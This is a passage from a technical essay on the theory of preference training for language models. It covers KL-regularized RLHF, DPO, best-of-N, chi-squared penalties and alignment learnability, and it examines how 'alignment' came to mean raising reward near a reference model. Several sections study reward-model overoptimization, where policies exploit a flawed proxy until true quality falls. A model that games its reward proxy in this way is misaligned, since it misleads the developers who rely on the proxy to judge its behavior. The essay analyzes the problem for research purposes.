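$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2b\,\big\lVert\mathbb E_x[\phi(x,\pi)]-\nu\big\rVert_{\Sigma_{\mathrm{off}}^{-1}} .$$

The number $b$ is the width of the uncertainty about the reward weights, $\phi(x,\pi)$ is the average feature vector of the responses that $\pi$ gives, and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{off}}$ adds up what the comparisons cover. If a developer sets the baseline $\nu$ to the average features of some existing policy, the right-hand side is zero for that policy. The new policy is therefore, with high probability, at least as good as the existing one by the measure $J$, even if the data cover very little.

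In the other situation, the learner can keep asking people for judgments. Xiong and colleagues use two policies. The first gives the best responses it can, and the second, the *enhancer*, is chosen so that comparing its responses with the first policy's is most informative. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible $J$, this method needs at most about $d^2/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, leaving out logarithmic factors, where $\gamma$ is the curvature term from the likelihood. Christiano and colleagues had kept collecting human judgments during training because their agents went wrong without them, and this bound gives that practice a theoretical guarantee.

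The bound depends on the number of reward features $d$, not on the size of the language model. Xiong and colleagues count this as an advantage of learning a reward first, and they mention sentiment and politeness as rewards that a small model can learn. It probably is an advantage for those rewards, but the linear assumption fixes in advance how many features a reward needs to capture what people intend.

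Making the reference policy part of the goal can also mean that the model that best meets the goal still usually gives bad responses. Suppose that the reference policy gives a good response, with reward 1, only 10 percent of the time, and otherwise gives responses with reward 0. With $\beta=1$, the policy that maximizes $J$ gives the good response about 23 percent of the time, so even a perfectly trained model gets reward 0 about 77 percent of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives the good response more than 99.9 percent of the time. Xiong and colleagues hold $\beta$ fixed in their theorems and suggest that developers try several values to find the best models. Developers would need a measure other than $J$ to compare those models, because $J$ itself changes with $\beta$.

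## Alignment defined as more reward near a reference model, 2024–2025

By 2024 a theorist could define alignment without mentioning people. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) starts with a reference language model and a reward function that scores each response. Its abstract describes the goal of alignment as changing the model so that it "results in a higher expected reward" while staying close to the original.

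The introduction refers to "a reward that captures human preferences", but the definitions don't mention people. They define a reward as any function from prompts and responses to numbers. A model is "an optimal aligned model" at divergence $\Delta$ if it has the highest expected reward of all models whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\Delta$. The "aligned family" consists of these optimal models as $\Delta$ varies.

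In January 2023, Zhu and colleagues still assumed that a human provides the true reward. The new definition doesn't require anyone to want what the reward measures. Even a function that rewards misspelled words has an optimal aligned model, so calling a model aligned conveys little unless one specifies the reward, the reference model and the allowed divergence. In return, Yang and colleagues' basic results hold for any reward.

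### Solving the objective

Yang and colleagues cap the divergence, whereas RLHF charges a price $\beta$ for it. The two versions have the same solutions, because for each cap that constrains the model some price leads to the same place. The version with a price has the exact solution on which DPO rests, $\pi^\star(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Moving the reward inside the logarithm of the penalty shows what any other policy loses. For a single prompt, the objective is

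$$-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^\star),$$

so a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best one by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^\star)$.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the solution with a language of three symbols, which the reference model produces with probabilities 1/5, 3/10 and 1/2. If the worst symbol gets a reward of zero, the rewards are $\log 6$, 0 and $\log 2$. Their figure uses a divergence of 0.11, which corresponds to $\beta\approx1.41$. The other two columns show the results when the objective puts less weight on staying close to the reference model.

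| | Reward | Reference | β = 1.41 | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol 1 | 1.79 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Symbol 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.0002 |
| Symbol 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.78 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.54 |

The formula multiplies each symbol's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. A symbol gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$, which is 0.92 when $\beta=1$, so symbol 3 loses probability even though it doesn't have the lowest reward.

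Since the formula only reweights the reference model's responses, it can neither add a response that the model never gives nor completely remove one that it sometimes gives. The exact solution thus satisfies one premise of the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, who showed that the right prompt can bring back a behavior that training makes rare but does not remove.

Yang and colleagues also prove that methods close to the optimum under this definition must produce nearly the same distribution over responses. If a method stays within the same divergence limit and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward, the shortfall formula above implies that its KL divergence from $\pi^\star$ is at most $\varepsilon/\beta$.

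### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) had used the same solution in reverse. Dividing each probability in the $\beta=1$ column by its reference value gives ratios of 2.4, 0.4 and 0.8, whose logarithms are 0.88, −0.92 and −0.22. The first two logarithms differ by 1.79, which is the difference between the rewards of symbols 1 and 2. A trained policy and its reference policy together determine the reward, except for a constant that may vary from prompt to prompt.

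The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in reward. In the example, it predicts that people choose symbol 1 over symbol 2 six times out of seven.

DPO puts the policy under training in place of $\pi^\star$ and adjusts it until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

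This is the old loss for fitting a reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

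Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the reward can be written as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ without loss of generality. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy, and every class of equivalent rewards contains one of this form. DPO turned preference training into a classification problem, with no reinforcement learning. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing posts and holding short dialogues, and it was much simpler to run. The paper left open how overoptimization would show up in DPO.

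### Best-of-N

The simplest way to raise expected reward is *best-of-$N$*, which requires no training. It draws $N$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Developers had noticed that it competes surprisingly well with reinforcement learning in how much reward it gains for a given divergence from the reference model, and Yang and colleagues wanted to explain why.

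They made two strong assumptions. The model is *memoryless*, meaning that it draws each of the $m$ symbols in a response independently from the same distribution, and the reward of a response is the sum of its symbols' rewards. Give the trained model a divergence of $\delta$ per symbol, and write $\phi_\delta$ for the optimal distribution over single symbols. A response drawn from the reference model has the same mix of symbols as $\phi_\delta$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-m\delta}$. Among $N=e^{m\delta}$ draws one should therefore find about one such response, and responses with clearly higher rewards are exponentially rarer. The winner will usually have that mix. With $\pi_N^m$ for the best-of-N distribution and $\phi_\delta^m$ for the optimal one, their main theorem is

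$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac1m\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_N^m\,\Vert\,\phi_\delta^m\big)=0 .$$

Because the divergence is divided by $m$, the theorem shows only that it vanishes per symbol. The total can still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the response's length.

In the three-symbol example, Yang and colleagues take responses of ten symbols, so that $N=e^{1.1}\approx3$, and call the average mix from best-of-3 "remarkably close" to the optimum. The rewards are further apart. Best-of-3 raises the average reward per symbol from 0.70 to about 0.87, while the optimal model reaches 1.01. This is because best-of-N has a divergence of about $\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$, so best-of-3 uses only 0.43 of the 1.1 allowed to the optimal model. The shortfall never exceeds 1 and becomes negligible for long responses, but these need an enormous $N$, about $10^{48}$ for 1,000 symbols with the same $\delta$.

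The theorem is therefore more useful as an explanation than as a practical method. Yang and colleagues also tested random distributions that the theorem doesn't cover. With more than 1,000 possible responses, the divergence between best-of-N and the optimal model stayed below 0.01 for every $N$ up to 1,000, which suggests that their similarity doesn't depend on the theorem's two assumptions.

### When more proxy reward means less true reward

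All of this concerns a single reward that is available to the method and also defines success. Developers have only a learned proxy for that reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured the consequences of optimizing such a proxy at OpenAI, shortly before ChatGPT came out.

Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model from the InstructGPT project, with 6 billion parameters, stand in for the humans. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxies on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the proxies while they tracked the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

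$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a'-b'\log d).$$

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-N the peak is at $d=a/2b$, and past $d=a/b$ the policy is worse than the one it started from. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which made the peak predictable. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$.

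Random error of the simplest kind cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A response whose proxy score is $s$ above average then has an expected true reward that is

$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

above average. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would never turn around. Since it did turn around, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise follows some other distribution or another kind of error is at work.

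The KL penalty did not help as expected. In these experiments the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down, so the penalty worked like stopping early. (Gao and colleagues warn that this could be sensitive to the training settings.)

They tied the work to the safety sense of alignment, writing that a theory of such failures could be critical for "avoiding dangerous misalignment of future AI systems". The experiment is limited evidence about such misalignment because the gold model is itself a reward model fitted to labelers' choices. The curves therefore measure the distance between two learned scores, and a policy that exploited the gold model's own mistakes would look like a success.

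DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments of the trained models' answers in place of the true reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these results well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well.

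The newest work in this line studies how far a given amount of data lets a policy move. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model responses whose true rewards come independently from a normal distribution, and prove that the achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,K\}}$, for $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$. The gain grows slowly with $M$ because data can help only with responses that appear in some comparison, and the best of $k$ normal draws grows only like $\sqrt{2\log k}$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 40 percent. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the predicted curve fit very well, though plain $\log M$ did almost as well for the smallest proxies.

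Aouad and colleagues define the "aligned" policy as the one that maximizes the *proxy* reward within the budget. They note that a larger budget eventually lowers this policy's true reward, which their theory treats as the correct standard. A policy can therefore be aligned under their definition and still get worse by that standard.

### A stronger penalty

The KL penalty protects poorly against overoptimization. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, first posted in July 2024, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the problem comes from existing methods making poor use of the information in the comparisons. They also consider the possibility that the comparisons contain too little information for any method to avoid overoptimization.

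Their measure of coverage for a policy $\pi$ is

$$C^\pi=\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

It equals 1 for the reference policy and is large for a policy that relies on responses which the reference policy rarely gives. It matters because the proxy learns from pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy, and its average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ is small only for responses like those. For any other policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

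$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[\,|\text{error}|\,\big]=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|\text{error}|\right]\le\sqrt{C^\pi\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

So $C^\pi$ tells a developer how far to trust the proxy's opinion of $\pi$. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, $C^\pi$ is also another standard measure of distance between distributions, the *chi-squared divergence*

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\Big)^2\right],\qquad C^\pi=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

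Penalizing this divergence amounts to deducting reward for uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues wanted such a deduction in 2023 but could not extend it directly to neural networks.

The KL penalty is weaker because its solution multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a response that the proxy badly overrates can become up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely, compared with about 11 times under the chi-squared penalty.

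Huang and colleagues turn this into a method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. They replace $\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $z+\log z$. The new term $z$ comes from the chi-squared penalty. They keep the logarithm, and with it some KL penalty, because the chi-squared penalty alone can push a probability to zero, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy.

An example with four responses shows the difference. The reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, and a worthless response the rest of the time, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The safe response has reward 1/2. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, and the learner has to determine which from the comparisons. With probability about 14 percent for large $n$, neither rare response appears in the data, so the learner cannot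 tell them apart and may pick the wrong one.

No method can reliably find the best response here, but a good one should do at least about as well as the safe response. DPO multiplies the odds of the overrated response against the safe one by $e^{1/(2\beta)}$. Those odds start at $1/n$, so whenever $\beta\le 1/(2\log n)$ the overrated response becomes at least as likely as the safe one, and the policy loses about a quarter of a point or more however large $n$ is. χPO with $\beta$ near $1/\sqrt n$ gives the overrated response a probability of order $1/\sqrt n$, so its loss shrinks as the data grow. DPO would avoid this failure with a somewhat larger $\beta$, so Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that on some problems no choice of $\beta$ gives DPO a comparable guarantee.

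The example also reproduces a puzzle from practice, that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its training data. In the example, that probability moves to a response that isn't in the data.

The general guarantee for χPO rests on four assumptions. Labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model. True rewards lie between 0 and $R$. The set of policies $\Pi$ that training can reach includes the ideal policy for the new penalty, and the rewards that those policies imply differ by at most $V$. Then for any comparison policy $\pi$ one can choose $\beta$ so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

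$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $J$ is the expected true reward and $\lesssim$ leaves out constants. Only the coverage of the comparison policy enters. For DPO and similar methods, the bound depends on the worst coverage of any policy that training could reach. The best $\beta$ depends on coverage that the developer doesn't know, and a safe default costs an extra factor of $\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$. The factor $e^{2R}$ comes from the Bradley–Terry model and affects all work of this type. Without that model, Huang and colleagues show, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of a single policy.

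χPO protects against one kind of gap between proxy and true reward, the kind that comes from having too few comparisons of the relevant responses. As in the theory of Zhu and colleagues, a mistake that labelers make consistently becomes part of the true reward.

### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward

A companion analysis of best-of-N allows for a wider gap. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define *inference-time alignment* as the task of producing a response with nearly the highest true reward $r^\star$, given a reference model and a flawed proxy $\hat r$. They don't ask where the proxy came from. The true reward may be the helpfulness of an answer, but it may also be the correctness of a proof, and the proxy may be wrong for any reason, including that labelers approve of the wrong things. The theory uses only the average squared error over the reference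 model's responses,

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y)-r^\star(y))^2\big].$$

Of the work discussed here, this comes closest to treating the signal only as evidence about the target, as safety researchers say one should. Earlier theory of best-of-N, including work by Yang and colleagues, gave no guarantee when the two rewards differ.

Even when $\varepsilon$ is small, best-of-$N$ can usually return a bad response if $N$ is large enough. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that one response in 10,000 is worthless, and that the proxy gives it the top score but scores every other response correctly. Then $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01. With this proxy, best-of-10 returns a worthless response about 0.1 percent of the time. As $N$ grows, the rate rises to about 10 percent at $N=1{,}000$, about 63 percent at $N=10{,}000$, and more than 99 percent at $N=50{,}000$.

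The main theorem about best-of-N weighs this danger against the benefit of searching. For a comparison policy with coverage $C$, and $N$ at least of order $C$, the shortfall in true reward is at most of order

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithms and the range of the rewards. The first term falls with $N$ because more draws make it likelier that a good response is among them. The second term rises because best-of-N can make any response up to $N$ times as likely as it was, so its own coverage can be as bad as $N$. The best compromise is $N$ of order $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which leaves a shortfall of order $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Matching lower bounds show that on some problems the loss really does grow like $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, and that no choice of $N$ guarantees better than $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ in general.

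A better method can do better than that. Huang and colleagues first prove that every method must lose at least $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ on some problem, and then give one that loses no more than a constant multiple of this. It samples from the solution to the chi-squared problem,

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\cdot\max\Big\{\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The method accepts or rejects draws from the reference model so that the accepted ones follow this distribution. Best-of-N uses one number to decide both how widely to search and how far to trust the proxy. Here $\beta$ controls the trust, and $N$ only determines how accurately the method can sample. In the example with one bad response in 10,000, $\beta=0.01$ keeps the probability of that response at about 1 percent or less, however many draws the developer can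 afford. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-N first improved and then lost accuracy as $N$ grew, while the new method kept its gains.

Best-of-N does well if no response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the reference policy. If the ratio of the two probabilities never exceeds $C_\infty$, then an $N$ of order $C_\infty$ (times a logarithm) reduces the loss to about $\sqrt{C_\infty\varepsilon^2}$. Huang and colleagues expect that $C_\infty$ is usually far larger than $C$.

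Choosing $N$ or $\beta$ well requires knowing roughly how large $\varepsilon$ is, which means comparing the proxy with the true reward on a sample of responses. This is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for tasks that people can't judge.

### Alignment without a reward

Every theorist so far had accepted that alignment means earning reward and had argued about how to earn it. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) rejects that premise: "the problem definition of alignment does not involve rewards at all!" It defines alignment as improving the quality of a model's responses using human preferences. It argues that existing theory shows that a method approaches the solution of the RLHF objective with the true reward, and that using this result to justify the objective is a "tautology".

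It also objects on statistical grounds that, in most of machine learning, a penalty tying the learner to its starting point should fade as data accumulate. In RLHF, neither keeping $\beta$ fixed nor shrinking it to zero gives developers the language model they want. A fixed $\beta$ keeps the trained model tied to the reference model however much human feedback it receives, and a $\beta$ that shrinks to zero leaves the model giving a single response to each prompt.

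The proposed alternative is to treat alignment as *distribution learning*. Assume that an ideal language model $\pi^\star$ exists and that people's choices reveal it:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{\pi^\star(y_1\mid x)^\gamma}{\pi^\star(y_1\mid x)^\gamma+\pi^\star(y_2\mid x)^\gamma},$$

where $\gamma>0$ sets how strongly a difference in probability shows up in the choices. The task is then to recover $\pi^\star$. Three training objectives follow. One fits the policy to the choices directly, much as DPO does. Another first fits a reward model and then trains the policy to reproduce its predicted preferences. The last minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^\star)$ and turns out to be RLHF with an added term that rewards variety.

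All three converge to the ideal model. For the first, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\Vert\hat\pi)\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The theorem assumes that $\pi^\star$ is among the policies in $\Pi$, that the log-probabilities vary within a fixed range, and that the responses people compared represent those of $\pi^\star$ well enough, as measured by $C_\Pi$. The bound for the RLHF-like objective replaces $C_\Pi$ with a constant that depends only on the simpler class of reward models. This may explain why RLHF often beats DPO in practice. In a summarization test with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the output of the corrected version of RLHF to human-written summaries 84 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for ordinary RLHF and 56 percent for DPO.

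The charge of tautology is fair, since a proof that a method reaches its goal cannot show that the goal is a good one. But it also applies to the new framework, which proves convergence to a model that it assumes to be ideal. That is a strong assumption. Suppose that 90 percent of people prefer a helpful answer to a harmful one, and that these are the only two answers. If $\gamma=1$, the "ideal" model gives the harmful answer 10 percent of the time. If $\gamma=0.5$, it does so about 1.2 percent of the time. The framework also still has a reward in effect, because $\gamma\log\pi^\star$ takes the reward's place in the Bradley–Terry model. It does restore something that the aligned family lacked, a target that exists before anyone picks a reward function or a divergence, though people's intentions can still shape that target only through their choices.

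### The same objective as a bandit problem

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies the objective but hardly mentions alignment. It starts from the expected true reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, has the same exponential solution, and calls the problem a KL-regularized contextual bandit. It uses "aligning" in passing to mean fitting a model to human feedback, and "aligned" in its everyday sense, as when it calls one set of data "more aligned" with a distribution.

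Zhao and colleagues ask how many human judgments a learner needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value of this objective. Earlier analyses, including that of Xiong and colleagues, gave a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same as for a problem with no KL term. Zhao and colleagues reduce this to order $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, and leaving out all other factors, the bound falls from a million judgments to 10,000.

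The improvement comes from the shortfall formula, by which a policy $\hat\pi$ loses exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\Vert\pi^\star)$. A small error in the estimated reward makes $\hat\pi$ differ slightly from $\pi^\star$, and the KL divergence between two nearby distributions grows with the square of their difference. The loss is therefore of order $1/\beta$ times the squared error of the reward estimate, and both fall like $1/n$. Earlier proofs bounded the loss by the error itself, which falls only like $1/\sqrt n$.

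The argument works only if the estimate is accurate for the final policy's responses. Zhao and colleagues arrange this in two stages. The learner first collects judgments of the reference model's responses and trains an intermediate policy on them. It then collects judgments of that policy's responses and refits the reward to all the data. The number of judgments in the first stage depends on coverage but not on $\varepsilon$, so poor coverage adds a fixed number of judgments instead of multiplying the total. With pairwise preferences, the number of judgments in each stage also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. A lower bound shows that no method can improve on $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ in general for small $\varepsilon$.

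The faster rate holds only because the objective includes closeness to the reference model. As $\beta$ shrinks and the objective approaches true reward alone, $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ grows, and it is no better than the older rate once $\beta \le \varepsilon$.

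## Alignment as a training stage and a learnability property, 2026

By 2026 the reward sense had reached the surveys and tutorials that newcomers learn from. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, January 2026), a survey of language-model theory, divides a model's life into six stages: data preparation, model preparation, training, alignment, inference and evaluation. The alignment stage consists of the processes, "most notably" RLHF, that adjust a model's behavior to human preferences.

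Gan and colleagues use "alignment" in two senses. They open their next chapter with "a trained and aligned model", meaning a model that has been through the earlier stages, so alignment there is a step that a developer finishes. But one of the two basic questions they set for the alignment stage is whether robust alignment is mathematically achievable. Companies already carry out the step routinely, so here alignment is again a result that training may fail to produce. The alignment chapter also covers the theorem by Wolf and colleagues on adversarial prompts, the problem of controlling systems smarter than their supervisors, and a debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason or only brings out abilities it already had.

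Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) define alignment twice in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, an October tutorial for signal-processing researchers. "Loosely speaking", alignment is a "performance guarantee" that a system will produce outcomes its user intends or prefers, without side effects or behaviors "such as deception or manipulation". "More technically", the alignment problem "involves fine-tuning or adjusting a base model" using feedback from human experts. A few pages later, they call the step after pretraining "alignment or fine-tuning".

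The two definitions describe different kinds of thing, although the words "more technically" imply that the second makes the first precise. The first is a guarantee about what a system will do, while the second is an activity that a developer can complete without obtaining any guarantee. The first mentions deception and manipulation, but the second does not, and none of the training objectives that follow has a term for either. Zeng and colleagues also state the problem, in a box, as training a model on demonstrations and preferences so that its outputs consistently "align with human values, ethical principles, and intended use cases". That is closer to the first definition, though it assumes that the dataset represents those values. The benchmarks they use to compare methods include commonsense reasoning and grade-school mathematics.

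### Which rewards a learner can learn

Learning theorists, meanwhile, had made alignment a property that a class of functions can have or lack. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) begins with the safety sense, "aligning AI agents to behave in accordance with human intentions", and then turns to the much narrower question of which classes of reward functions a learner can learn well enough to choose good responses. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues had cited Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient among the results that might help with the safety problem.

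Rewards in this problem are binary, so $r(x,y)$ is 1 if $y$ is a good response to the prompt $x$ and 0 if it is bad. The true reward $r^\star$ is unknown but belongs to a known class $\mathcal R$. The reference policy is unreliable but useful, because for almost every prompt it gives a good response with probability at least $\gamma$:

$$\Pr_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^\star(x,y)=1\big]\ge\gamma .$$

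The learner trains on $m$ prompts, each with $k$ responses from the reference policy that are correctly labeled as good or not. It then gets a new prompt with $k$ fresh responses and must pick a good one.

The class $\mathcal R$ is *alignment learnable* if some learner, with finite $k$ and $m$, picks a good response to a new prompt with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on all but at most a fraction $\delta$ of training sets. The learner must be able to do this for all $\gamma$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1. For each choice of these three values, the same $k$ and $m$ must work for every true reward in the class, every distribution of prompts, and every reference policy that meets the condition on $\gamma$.

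The learner can only choose from the candidates it has, so $k$ must be large enough to include a good one. All $k$ are bad with probability at most $(1-\gamma)^k\le e^{-\gamma k}$, and this is no more than $\varepsilon$ when

$$k\ge\frac1\gamma\log\frac1\varepsilon .$$

If $\gamma=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the right-hand side is 34.5, so 35 candidates are enough. The full theorem also accounts for picking a bad candidate when a good one is present. It splits the permitted error equally between the two failures, so $\varepsilon$ becomes $\varepsilon/2$ and the number rises to 39.

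Whether a finite $m$ exists depends on how many separate choices the class leaves open. Take $d$ pairs of responses, where $y_i^{(0)}$ and $y_i^{(1)}$ are two responses to a prompt $x_i$. The class *shatters* these pairs if for every string of bits $b=(b_1,\dots,b_d)$ it contains a reward function $r_b$ with

$$r_b\big(x_i,y_i^{(b_i)}\big)=1\quad\text{and}\quad r_b\big(x_i,y_i^{(1-b_i)}\big)=0\qquad\text{for every } i .$$

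In other words, whichever response one picks as the good one in each pair, some reward function in the class matches all $d$ choices. The *alignment dimension* of $\mathcal R$ is the largest $d$ for which it shatters some set of $d$ pairs, or infinite if there is no largest. Shattering $d$ pairs requires at least $2^d$ reward functions, so a class of eight functions has dimension at most 3. The class of all reward functions on infinitely many prompts has infinite dimension, and for this class, labels for any number of pairs give no information about the next pair.

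Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is alignment learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

When the dimension is finite, the learner first trains a comparator on pairs that contain one good and one bad response. In ordinary classification, the VC dimension measures how many points a class of functions can label in every possible way. The alignment dimension plays the same role for the comparator, so known results bound how much data it needs. The learner then runs a round-robin tournament among the $k$ candidates. If $G$ of them are good, $B$ are bad, and the comparator decides every mixed pair correctly, then each good response beats all $B$ bad ones, while a bad response can beat at most the other $B-1$ bad ones. The response with the most wins is therefore good, however the comparator decides between two good or two bad responses.

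Leaving out logarithms, the number of training prompts this requires is at most of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon}\Big(d+\log\frac1\delta\Big).$$

The factor $k^2$ appears because the comparator must be correct on all the mixed pairs at once. With 39 candidates and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the first fraction is already about 1.5 million. That is only an upper bound, and the smallest sufficient number is an open question.

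When the dimension is infinite, no amount of data is enough. For any $m$ and $k$, one can find more than $4mk^2$ shattered pairs, let the reference policy spread its responses evenly over them, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which response is good. The training data reveal at most $mk$ of these pairs. With probability at least 3/4, none of the $k$ test candidates comes from a revealed pair. The learner's choice is then bad with probability 1/2, so its expected error is at least 3/8.

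The theorem implies that picking a good response can be far easier than learning which responses are good, so the usual recipe of learning a reward first and then applying best-of-N can fail even on an easy problem. Suppose that every prompt has two possible responses, A and B. A is always good, while B is good for some prompts and bad for others, in any pattern. A learner that fits a reward function to the data can wrongly rate B as good for every prompt it hasn't seen, and then choose it. But the alignment dimension of this class is zero, and a learner needs no data because it can pick A whenever A is among the candidates.

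Pessimism, the remedy that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2023, also works in this example but fails in a variation where A and B swap roles for one unknown prompt. For a new prompt, the learner cannot rule out that only A is good or that only B is good, so a pessimistic learner has no response that is good under every reward function that fits the data. The tournament still succeeds because the alignment dimension of this class is 1.

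The result is elegant, and the reward is learned from scratch, whereas Huang and colleagues took a flawed proxy as given. But the theory assumes that labels are always correct, and it doesn't yet cover the kind of data RLHF depends on. Hanneke and colleagues leave real-valued rewards and pairwise preferences to future work, and call that extension "more significant and challenging".

They describe their problem as "weak-to-strong learning". With the numbers above, the weak model is a reference policy that is right 20 percent of the time, and the strong one is a selector that is right 99.9 percent of the time. This is *boosting*, a classical learning-theory method for turning a slightly reliable predictor into a very reliable one. In alignment research, the phrase already meant training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than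 themselves. Gan and colleagues use it in that sense, which differs from boosting, where the supervisor is never the weak party.

### Correct answers as alignment

Binary rewards also fit a newer kind of training, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each response, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution or running code against tests. The reward is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it doesn't. Hanneke and colleagues write that this "exactly matches our formulation", so under their formulation, picking the correct answer to a mathematics problem from 39 candidates is a case of alignment.

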